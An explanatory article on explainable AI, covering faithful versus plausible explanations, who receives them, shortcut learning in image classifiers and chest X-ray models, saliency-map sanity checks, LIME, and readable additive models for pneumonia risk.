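# Explainable artificial intelligence: what counts as an explanation of a model's decision and who it serves

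## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and who asks for one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of giving people reasons for a machine-learning model's decisions. The name is fairly new. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The builders of medical advice programs were already working on the problem in the 1970s.

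A machine-learning model is a calculation that turns inputs into an output, with its details set by data rather than by a programmer. A bank that lends to individuals, for example, has records of what past borrowers earned, how long they had held their jobs, how many payments they had missed, and whether they repaid. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the recorded repayments as closely as possible. The bank then enters a new applicant's details, gets a score, and approves the loan if the score is above a cut-off and refuses it otherwise. Each input, such as income or missed payments, is called a *feature*.

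Some models are simple enough to print on a card. Suppose the bank's model gives 30 points for an income above $3,000 a month, adds 20 for five years or more in the same job, and subtracts 15 for every payment missed in the last two years. The bank lends to applicants who score 30 or more. An applicant who earns $3,500 a month, has been in her job for two years and missed one payment last winter scores 15, so the bank turns her down. She can check the sum herself. Many of the models that XAI deals with are too complex for that. A neural network passes the same three features through many layers of weighted sums, and thousands or even millions of weights can affect the score. Someone with enough time could do all the arithmetic by hand and still not know why the bank turned the applicant down.

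### The black box

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) traces this opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, when a company or government agency keeps the model to itself. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code or a table of weights even when these are public. The third is scale and complexity, which make a large learned model opaque even to an expert with full access, because it does not work in steps that correspond to those of human reasoning.

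Publishing the bank's points card would end the secrecy, and a patient clerk could make up for an applicant's lack of technical knowledge. Neither remedy would help with the neural network, because its engineers can look at every weight and still not see why one applicant failed. XAI is mostly an attempt to deal with this last problem, though a bank's model may be both complex and secret. A company may also have an honest reason for secrecy. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit card company that tells customers why it flagged a payment, for instance because the amount was exactly $500.00, and so teaches fraudsters to avoid round amounts.

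### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Developers can avoid complexity by building an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can follow its calculation, like the points card. Or they can keep a complex model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards without changing the model. Many such methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. They feed in altered copies of the application, with a higher income or one fewer missed payment, record how the score changes, and turn the results into something a person can read, such as an importance score for each feature or the smallest change that would have got the loan approved. Other methods also use the model's internal numbers. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the remedy for an algorithm nobody can follow is a second algorithm, often a complicated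 one. The second algorithm's account of the first can be wrong, and some researchers conclude that nobody should use a model that people can't follow for important decisions.

The points card avoids this risk because the model is its own explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns against assuming the same of other models that are called interpretable. Its example is attention, a component of language models that gives each word of the input a weight. Some researchers read these weights as a built-in explanation of which words had mattered. Others then trained models that closely matched the original model's predictions with different attention weights, which casts doubt on that reading. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify.

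Researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), in a 2020 technical report on testing AI systems, defines interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works" and explainability as the level of understanding how the system "came up with a given result". By these definitions, an engineer may understand how neural networks work and still be unable to explain why one of them refused a particular loan. Few authors keep to this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg use the two words interchangeably and say so in a footnote. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, also uses both to mean how well a person could understand a decision, and reserves "explanation" for the act of explaining it to someone. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*,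 note that the terms are commonly mixed and do not separate them strictly either. The word in a paper's title is therefore a poor guide to its content, and it is more useful to check whether people can understand the model by inspecting it or whether a second method describes it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one output. The applicant's score of 15, for example, is 30 points for income minus 15 for the missed payment. A *global* explanation covers how the model behaves in general, and for the bank's model the whole card is one. The two are easy to confuse. "Income carries the most weight" is true of the card as a whole, but income did not contribute to this refusal, because the applicant got full points for it.

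### Faithful or only plausible

Suppose the bank's letter nevertheless gives "insufficient income" as the reason. The applicant would probably believe it, since banks often refuse people for that reason. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it matches what the model computed, so the letter would be plausible but not faithful. A print-out of every weight in a neural network, by contrast, would be completely faithful but convince nobody.

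Jacovi and Goldberg warn about text generators that learn from explanations people have written and then supply a written reason for each of another model's decisions. Such a generator is trained to write sentences that resemble a human's reasons, but nothing ensures that those sentences describe the other model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this could be the worst case of all in a courtroom, where a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason, and believe that the reason explains how the model made the prediction.

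Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest to see whether the decision changes, or the lowest-ranked to see whether it stays the same. They compare near-identical inputs, expecting similar decisions to have similar explanations. They also check whether two models that make the same predictions have matching explanations.

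Each test rests on an assumption that may fail. Deletion works well on the points card, where every feature adds or subtracts its own amount. It works badly on a model that counts a missed payment against only those applicants with low incomes, because the two features act together and neither has a separate contribution. Comparing two models assumes that models with the same outputs reach them in the same way, but two scorecards can sort the same applicants identically using different criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg describe these as the assumptions researchers use, without claiming that they hold.

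They also think that post-hoc methods cannot be strictly faithful. Such an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it is wrong. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of similar inputs. That seems sensible for a developer who looks at thousands of cases. An applicant with one refusal letter gets little from a good average, and would need a measure of how faithful the explanation is in her own case. They leave it to others to develop such measures.

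An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is false, so a study that finds improved decisions has not shown that the explanations were true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment. Imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

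### What people want when they ask why

Faithfulness concerns the relation between an explanation and a model. Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, looked instead at how people explain things to one another, surveying more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation is. He argued that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful.

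Miller's main finding is that why-questions are contrastive. People ask why something happened instead of something else they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. The right answer can therefore change with the foil, even when the program and its input stay the same. His example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures of small animals by features such as legs, eyes, wings and sting. In his simplified table, a bee has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a sting. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture as a bee and not a fly, the sting is a good answer, but the six legs are not, because flies also have six. If the foil is a spider, the six legs are a good answer.

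People also select one or two causes of an event from a great many, and hardly ever expect the complete cause. The refused applicant would have got the loan with 30 points if she had not missed the payment, or with 35 if she had been in her job for five years. "You missed a payment" and "you have not been in your job long enough" are both true, contrastive and complete enough for everyday purposes, so the bank can choose which to tell her.

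An explanation has to be selective for people to be able to use it, but selection also lets whoever supplies the explanation leave out the reason that matters most. Martens and colleagues describe a bank that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller request. Every statement in the explanation is correct, but the bank deliberately omits that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man.

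Miller's survey also found that statistics satisfy people less than causes do. Telling a loan applicant that most applicants like her default is a poor answer without an explanation of why they default. The survey found too that explanation is social, in that the person explaining fits the answer to what they believe the listener already knows, and the listener can ask further questions.

The point about statistics is a problem for learned models. When the user in Miller's example asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider", and it has no deeper reason to give. A bank's model has the same limitation, since it may predict well from features that correlate with repayment but don't cause it. Martens and colleagues therefore distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am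 I not credit-worthy", two questions that applicants tend to confuse. An explanation of the model answers only the first.

Miller's evidence comes largely from people explaining things to each other. He cites an argument that it also applies to explanations from machines, because people attribute human-like traits to machines and so expect the same sort of explanation from them. Even if that is right, his findings describe what listeners accept, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A developer who followed them exactly could still build a system whose explanations are short, contrastive and suited to the listener but incorrect.

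### What MYCIN could do

Some early programs could answer why-questions with their actual reasons. One was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It reached its conclusions by applying several hundred hand-written rules that its builders had obtained from specialists. One rule, in English, is that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that it is *Neisseria*.

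*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the explanation facility of the program they built. They composed all the rules from 60 basic elements, each with a template for turning it into English, so the program could print any rule in readable form. The program also recorded each consultation as a tree of goals, with the rules it had tried for each goal, whether they had succeeded, and if not, which condition had failed.

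In one published consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) and adds that, under rule 037, if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is 0.8 evidence for a particular family of gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up a level, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also move down a level with HOW. When the doctor asks how it was established that the organism is gram-negative, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question. The program could even answer a simple contrastive question, such as why it had not reached a particular conclusion, by looking up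 what had stopped it from using the rules that would have led there.

These explanations were faithful almost by construction, because the program displayed the same rule it had run. A neural network has no such rule to display. Its developers can record every step of its calculation as completely as MYCIN's builders could, but the steps are multiplications of weights that no specialist ever put into words.

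A doctor who typed WHY into MYCIN got a true account of what the program had done, but she had to know already whether the rule it used was a good one. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that a simple rule about the antibiotic tetracycline and young children puzzled him. Doctors avoid giving young children the drug because it can discolour teeth that are still forming, but a bare rule against prescribing it does not contain that reason. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the earlier work he was recalling, argues more generally that such rules are a compressed form of knowledge about disease, and that one can justify them only by going back to that knowledge.

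### The recipients

The doctor at MYCIN's terminal is one kind of *recipient*, a person who is given an explanation. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) drew on more than 100 publications to establish who wants explanations and why, and distinguished five classes of recipient.

| Recipient | For example | What they want to do with an explanation |
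|---|---|---|
| Developer | an engineer who builds the model | check that it works as intended, correct mistakes, make it more accurate |
| User | a doctor, loan officer or judge | tell when to rely on an output and when to challenge it |
| Affected party | a patient, a job or loan applicant, a defendant | find out whether the decision was fair |
| Deployer | a hospital manager who brings in a diagnosis system | get staff to accept the system, make sure that it complies with the law |
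| Regulator | a lawyer, politician or ethicist who sets the rules | judge whether a system deserves trust, establish who is to blame for a mistake |

The people who receive explanations differ in what they know. Dhar and colleagues rate developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field where the model is used, doctors and bankers the reverse, and patients and customers low on both. They match developers and auditors with global explanations, and the people who use a model or are affected by its decisions with local ones. Those affected may also want to contest a decision, and European law gives some of them a right to an explanation.

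Martens and colleagues classify explanations by purpose: to win acceptance for a system, justify individual decisions, expose faulty reasoning, improve the model, and help everyone involved learn. These purposes can conflict. A deployer who wants acceptance needs only a convincing explanation, whether or not it is faithful to the model. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs a faithful one, but the deployer normally supplies it.

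It is less certain how well such lists describe real people. Langer and colleagues say that most of their sources assert that explanations serve these ends, and only a minority tested it. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems. All but two had worked in more than one role, and what they needed to know depended on the role. They wanted to hear how a system fails as much as how it works, and some needed to understand it well enough to explain it to somebody else. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had. This suggests that not everyone is waiting for an explanation, but the interviewees were mid-career or senior, all held postgraduate degrees, and they could often ask an engineer they trusted, which a person with a refusal letter cannot do.

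Langer and colleagues note that an explanation can show someone that a system is unfair without making it fairer. Assessing an explanation of a model's decision therefore means establishing who asks, what they ask, whether the answer is true of the model, and what they can do with it. The applicant with 15 points asks why the bank refused her a loan rather than granting it. If the bank names the missed payment, the answer is true, and she can apply again once that payment is more than two years old. If it names her time in the job, the answer is also true, but she has to stay there for another three years. If it names her income, the answer is false, and her score will still be 15 even if she gets a raise.

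## Image classifiers that looked at the wrong thing: explanations for developers

Developers usually judge an image classifier by its accuracy on pictures kept back from training. If those pictures share a quirk with the training pictures, a classifier that relies on the quirk will still score well. This happened with PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare classifiers that recognise horses, boats, cars and seventeen other kinds of object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines two classifiers that did well on it, a deep neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector model. They were almost equally good at ranking pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The neural network's average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier does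 this, was 81.60%, and the Fisher vector model's was 80.45%.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heat maps of individual decisions. A *heat map*, or saliency map, is a copy of the picture in which the colour of each pixel shows how much that pixel mattered to the score. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. The photographs came from Flickr, and about a fifth of those with horses had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organisers of the benchmark nor the people who competed on it noticed the tags for many years.

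The researchers checked by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer classified it as a horse, while the neural network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified the car as a horse.

A cue like this tag is a *shortcut*, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on the real task. Machine-learning researchers also call the problem "Clever Hans" behaviour, a term that *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces to animal psychology. Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, and a commission of experts apparently confirmed it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how Pfungst discovered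 that Hans was reading cues in the questioner's posture, because he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst's test and the edited photographs both remove the suspected cue to see whether the right answers stop.

### How a gradient map works

The earliest heat maps used the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes when an input changes. The developer picks a class, say "horse", and the network scores the picture for that class. Software then works out how much the score would rise or fall if each pixel alone became very slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to find how each weight affects the error, can do this for all pixels in a single backward pass. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so the software combines them into one number, which sets the pixel's colour on the heat map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity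 Checks for Saliency Maps*, write the gradient as E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where x is the picture and S the score.

A gradient map shows which pixels a model's score is sensitive to, and these may not be the pixels that produced the score. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and the model's score is 3 times the brightness of pixel A plus 0.5 times the brightness of pixel B. The gradient is 3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the map highlights A. But if A has a brightness of 0.1 and B has a brightness of 0.9, A adds only 0.3 to the score and B adds 0.45. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this with a network that played the video game Breakout. The gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, because they marked the places where a ball would have changed the network's score most.

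Several later methods try to measure contribution instead. The simplest multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, which gives the 0.3 and 0.45 above. *Integrated gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a *reference case*, such as an all-black picture, to the actual picture, so it explains the difference between the two. Others approximate Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag, passes the score back through the model one layer at a time. If a unit holds 8 points of the score and got three quarters of its input from one unit in the layer below and a quarter from another, those two units receive 6 and 2 points. The points that reach the pixels add up to the original score.

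### LIME

Gradient methods and layer-wise relevance propagation need access to the inside of the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with different random patches greyed out, and runs each copy through the model to get a score. It then fits a simple model to these scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The simple model is a sum with one weight for each patch, and these patch weights are the explanation.

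Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 of showing a wolf, and the picture has just two patches, the snow and the animal. With the animal greyed out, the probability is 0.80. With the snow greyed out, it is 0.20. Let the original count fully and each altered copy count half. LIME then looks for a weight *s* for the snow and a weight *a* for the animal that make this sum as small as possible:

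(0.90 − s − a)² + ½ (0.80 − s)² + ½ (0.20 − a)²

The weights are s = 0.76 for the snow and a = 0.16 for the animal. The snow mattered almost five times as much as the animal, which is a problem for the developer because the classifier relied mainly on the background.

The general rule is to choose the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier, the sum runs over the sampled copies z, and π(z) is the weight for closeness. Ribeiro and colleagues set this weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. (The half in the example corresponds to D = 1 and σ² of about 1.44.) The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In their version it is zero up to a chosen number of patches and infinite above that, which caps the length of the explanation.

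A weighted sum cannot describe every classifier's behavior. Suppose the classifier requires both the snow and the animal, so it gives the original a score of 1 and both altered copies a score of 0. The best fit gives each patch a weight of 0.4 and so predicts 0.4 for each altered copy instead of 0. The sum of errors is 0.2, a hundred times what it was in the first example, and a developer who checks it will know not to rely on the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this kind of estimate. They also mention a model that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, which patches cannot capture since the tone covers the whole image.

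"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether LIME's explanations were true to the model by using classifiers whose reasons were known. These classifiers judged product reviews using at most ten words from any review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence for simple text models, but it does not settle how well LIME does on a large image network, where nobody knows which parts of the image the network relied on.

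### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

To find out whether explanations help people, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students had to say whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent judges read the replies to decide who had mentioned the snow.

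Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The change was large, but the study was small and had no comparison group that looked at the same pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have realised on a second look that the classifier was using the snow, since nearly half had already suspected it. The case was also easy because there was only one shortcut, which anybody can recognise once it is highlighted.

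Another of their experiments tested whether explanations could help people improve a model. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. The researchers recruited people online who were not machine-learning experts and knew nothing about the web pages, showed them explanations, and asked them to mark words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, which took under 11 minutes of people's time for each final classifier, accuracy on the web pages had clearly improved.

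### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to see what they had learned. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative X-rays came from different places. The positives came from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific articles and websites, and the negatives from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital. Any difference between the collections therefore predicted the diagnosis.

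The networks did well on held-back X-rays from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with a version of integrated gradients that uses many reference cases instead of one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the markers labeling the patient's left or right side, which had a different style in each collection.

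The researchers checked this by editing the images, as with the copyright tag. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive one and rose for the negative one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much as the marker swap did, and only about four raised the odds for the negative one more than the marker swap did. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds.

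DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at another hospital, without heat maps, can miss some shortcuts because they work there too. In the Spanish data, patients' positions also differed between positive and negative X-rays, so part of the performance that the networks kept there may also have come from a shortcut. They conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable models that a systematic review found a year into the pandemic.

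### Randomising the model

In both the horse and X-ray cases, the researchers formed a hypothesis from a heat map and then confirmed it by changing the picture. A developer who skips the second step is relying on the map alone, and Adebayo and colleagues showed that some maps depend very little on the model.

They reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if they destroyed what it had learned. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output to the first layer. At each stage they made new heat maps of the same pictures and compared them with the original maps.

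The plain gradient map changed when the network's weights were randomized, as it should. So did the map from Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer and highlights broad regions. The map from guided backpropagation, which works like the plain gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

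Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a picture of a bird, the outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values was gone. This happens because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible whatever the gradients are. In certain networks, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, which is a good reason to put more weight on Lapuschkin and colleagues' edited photographs than on their maps.

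In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training data, so that a network could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new pictures. The guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. They also found that the heat maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. Such heat maps are plausible without being faithful. A developer who sees the outline of a bird is likely to think that the network recognised the bird, but she would see much the same outline if the network had learned nothing.

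*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that these results depend on the task. It tested networks trained to label one of two objects in each picture and ignore the other. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so both passed. A dependence on the task makes sense, because in a photograph with one object in the middle, a good map and a mere outline would highlight the same thing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) is closer to the original finding. Of the eight methods it compared, all those that leave the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to randomisation.

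Researchers have since begun running the test on their own methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps move away from the originals as more layers become random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't establish that, because passing only means that the map depends on the model in some way. A method that coloured the pixels according to a scrambled list of the network's weights would pass, because its map for a random network would be completely different, but its maps would be useless. Failing the test is still a good reason to reject a method for finding faults in a model.

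### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* claims that, in the extreme case, a single test image is enough to reveal a fault like the classifier's reliance on the copyright tag, but that image has to contain the tag. If one in five horse pictures has a tag, a developer who inspects five at random has about a 67% chance of seeing at least one tag. She then has to realise that the highlighted corner indicates a fault, which is easy with a copyright tag but harder with something subtle.

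Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training pictures to test whether explanations would reveal them. They used X-rays of children's hands, which doctors use to estimate bone age, and added a hospital tag to the pictures of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if adding it to other pictures switched the model's answer to the class paired with that shortcut more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

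They then compared the heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut, scoring identical images 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. On hand X-rays with a tag, the plain gradient map scored 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods could reliably detect the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what they were looking for.

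The defect is harder to notice for a developer who does not suspect the tag and looks only at pictures without one. The researchers compared maps from defective and sound models on such pictures and concluded that the maps would not alert her. Their figures are less clear-cut, because for three of the four heat-map methods the similarity between the two models' maps was about 0.3 to 0.4, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but a developer normally has no sound model to compare hers with, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

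In the 2022 study, researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, or a score for how much the answer depended on a named concept such as stripes. Without a warning about shortcuts, people who saw only predictions gave the defective model a median of 4, and each kind of explanation only lowered the median to 3. When the researchers told participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 with the concept scores and stayed at 3 with the heat maps. However, concept scores can reveal a shortcut only if somebody thinks of the concept first.

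There is some evidence, however, that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure how well any kind of explanation detects an unknown shortcut, and argues that some may be effective. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found an unsuspected shortcut, which they had missed when they looked through heat maps for all twenty kinds of object by eye. They then used software to shrink the maps to the same size and group similar ones, so that they could look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. One group of aeroplane pictures had its highlights along the border, where padding had been added to make the pictures square. The padding around an aeroplane was usually plain blue, and their neural network, which had done so well on the horses, was using it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its answers.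 In this case, finding the shortcut took a computer to sort the heat maps and a person to recognise what the odd group had in common.

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each respond to one property of an X-ray, such as sharpness, and tests whether that property is enough to tell positive images from negative ones. Sharpness and contrast were each enough in COVIDx, a public collection put together by computer scientists, but neither was enough in three collections curated by medical professionals. Developers don't need a heat map for this approach, but they do need a list of properties to check.

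### What the highlighted patch does not show

Sharpness is a problem for heat maps because it has no location. A network that classifies X-rays by how sharp the lungs look may produce a map that highlights the lungs, but so may a network that has found signs of infection there. The developer sees the same map in both cases and will probably find it reassuring.

The wolf example has the same problem, even though the shortcut was easy to see. Most of the students concluded that the classifier was using snow, and the researchers counted this as correct. But the classifier also predicted "wolf" when the bottom of the picture was merely light, so it may have been responding to brightness. "Snow" was the students' own word for what they saw in the highlighted patch. A heat map from a method that has passed its tests can show a developer which part of a picture affected the score, but not which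 feature of that part the model used.

A developer can learn more by experiment, for instance by replacing the snow with pale sand and checking whether the model still classifies the husky as a wolf. This is why a heat map is more useful to her than to most other recipients. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, observe that engineers easily read plots of which inputs mattered, while the people who have to act on a model's output want to know why one input mattered more than another and what would happen if something changed. A developer can edit the picture and rerun the model as often as she likes, but a doctor who gets one X-ray with the lungs highlighted usually can't. Whether the highlighting makes the doctor's diagnosis more accurate is a separate question.

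## A pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective: models built to be read

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). A model would estimate each patient's risk of dying. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics, telling them to call if they didn't feel better (Caruana, talk, 2017).

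Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is an older method that adds up weighted features, much as the bank's points card does. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers decided the neural networks were too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

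They changed their minds about the networks because of another method in the study, which produced if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that followed the rule would send asthmatic patients home, even though earlier ones had survived because doctors kept them in. Tests on data held back for testing would not have revealed this problem, just as such tests did not reveal the copyright tag, because hospitals had treated those patients in the same way.

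The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could see its negative weight on asthma and change it.

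### One curve for each feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It is a *generalised additive model* with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It works like a points card on which each feature has a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that scores can be added without pushing the probability below 0 or above 1. β₀ is a baseline score, the same for every patient. Each xⱼ is the patient's value for one feature, such as age, and fⱼ is the curve that gives the score for that value. Each fᵢⱼ is a grid that gives a score for two features together.

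In logistic regression every fⱼ is a straight line, so each extra year of age adds the same amount. The age curve in the pneumonia model is flat up to about 50, rises slowly until the mid-60s, and then climbs steeply. The grids are for features that act together. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among patients without cancer, risk rose with age. A coloured grid can show this pattern in a form people can still read, which separate curves for age and cancer cannot do.

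*Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023) describes how the software learns the curves. The software fits very small decision trees, each using only one feature. A tree for age might split the patients at 70. If more of the older group died than the model currently predicts, the tree gives that group a positive correction, and the software adds a small fraction of it to the age curve. The software cycles through all the features many times in this way, building the age curve from all the age trees. Because each step is so small, the order of the features hardly matters.

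Once the curves are finished, the software ranks every pair of features by how well the pair accounts for the remaining errors. The pneumonia model had 46 features, which form 1,035 possible pairs. The final model included 10 of those pairs, for a total of 56 terms. The researchers trained it 100 times on different random samples of the patients and averaged the results. They used the spread between the 100 versions to calculate error bars for each curve.

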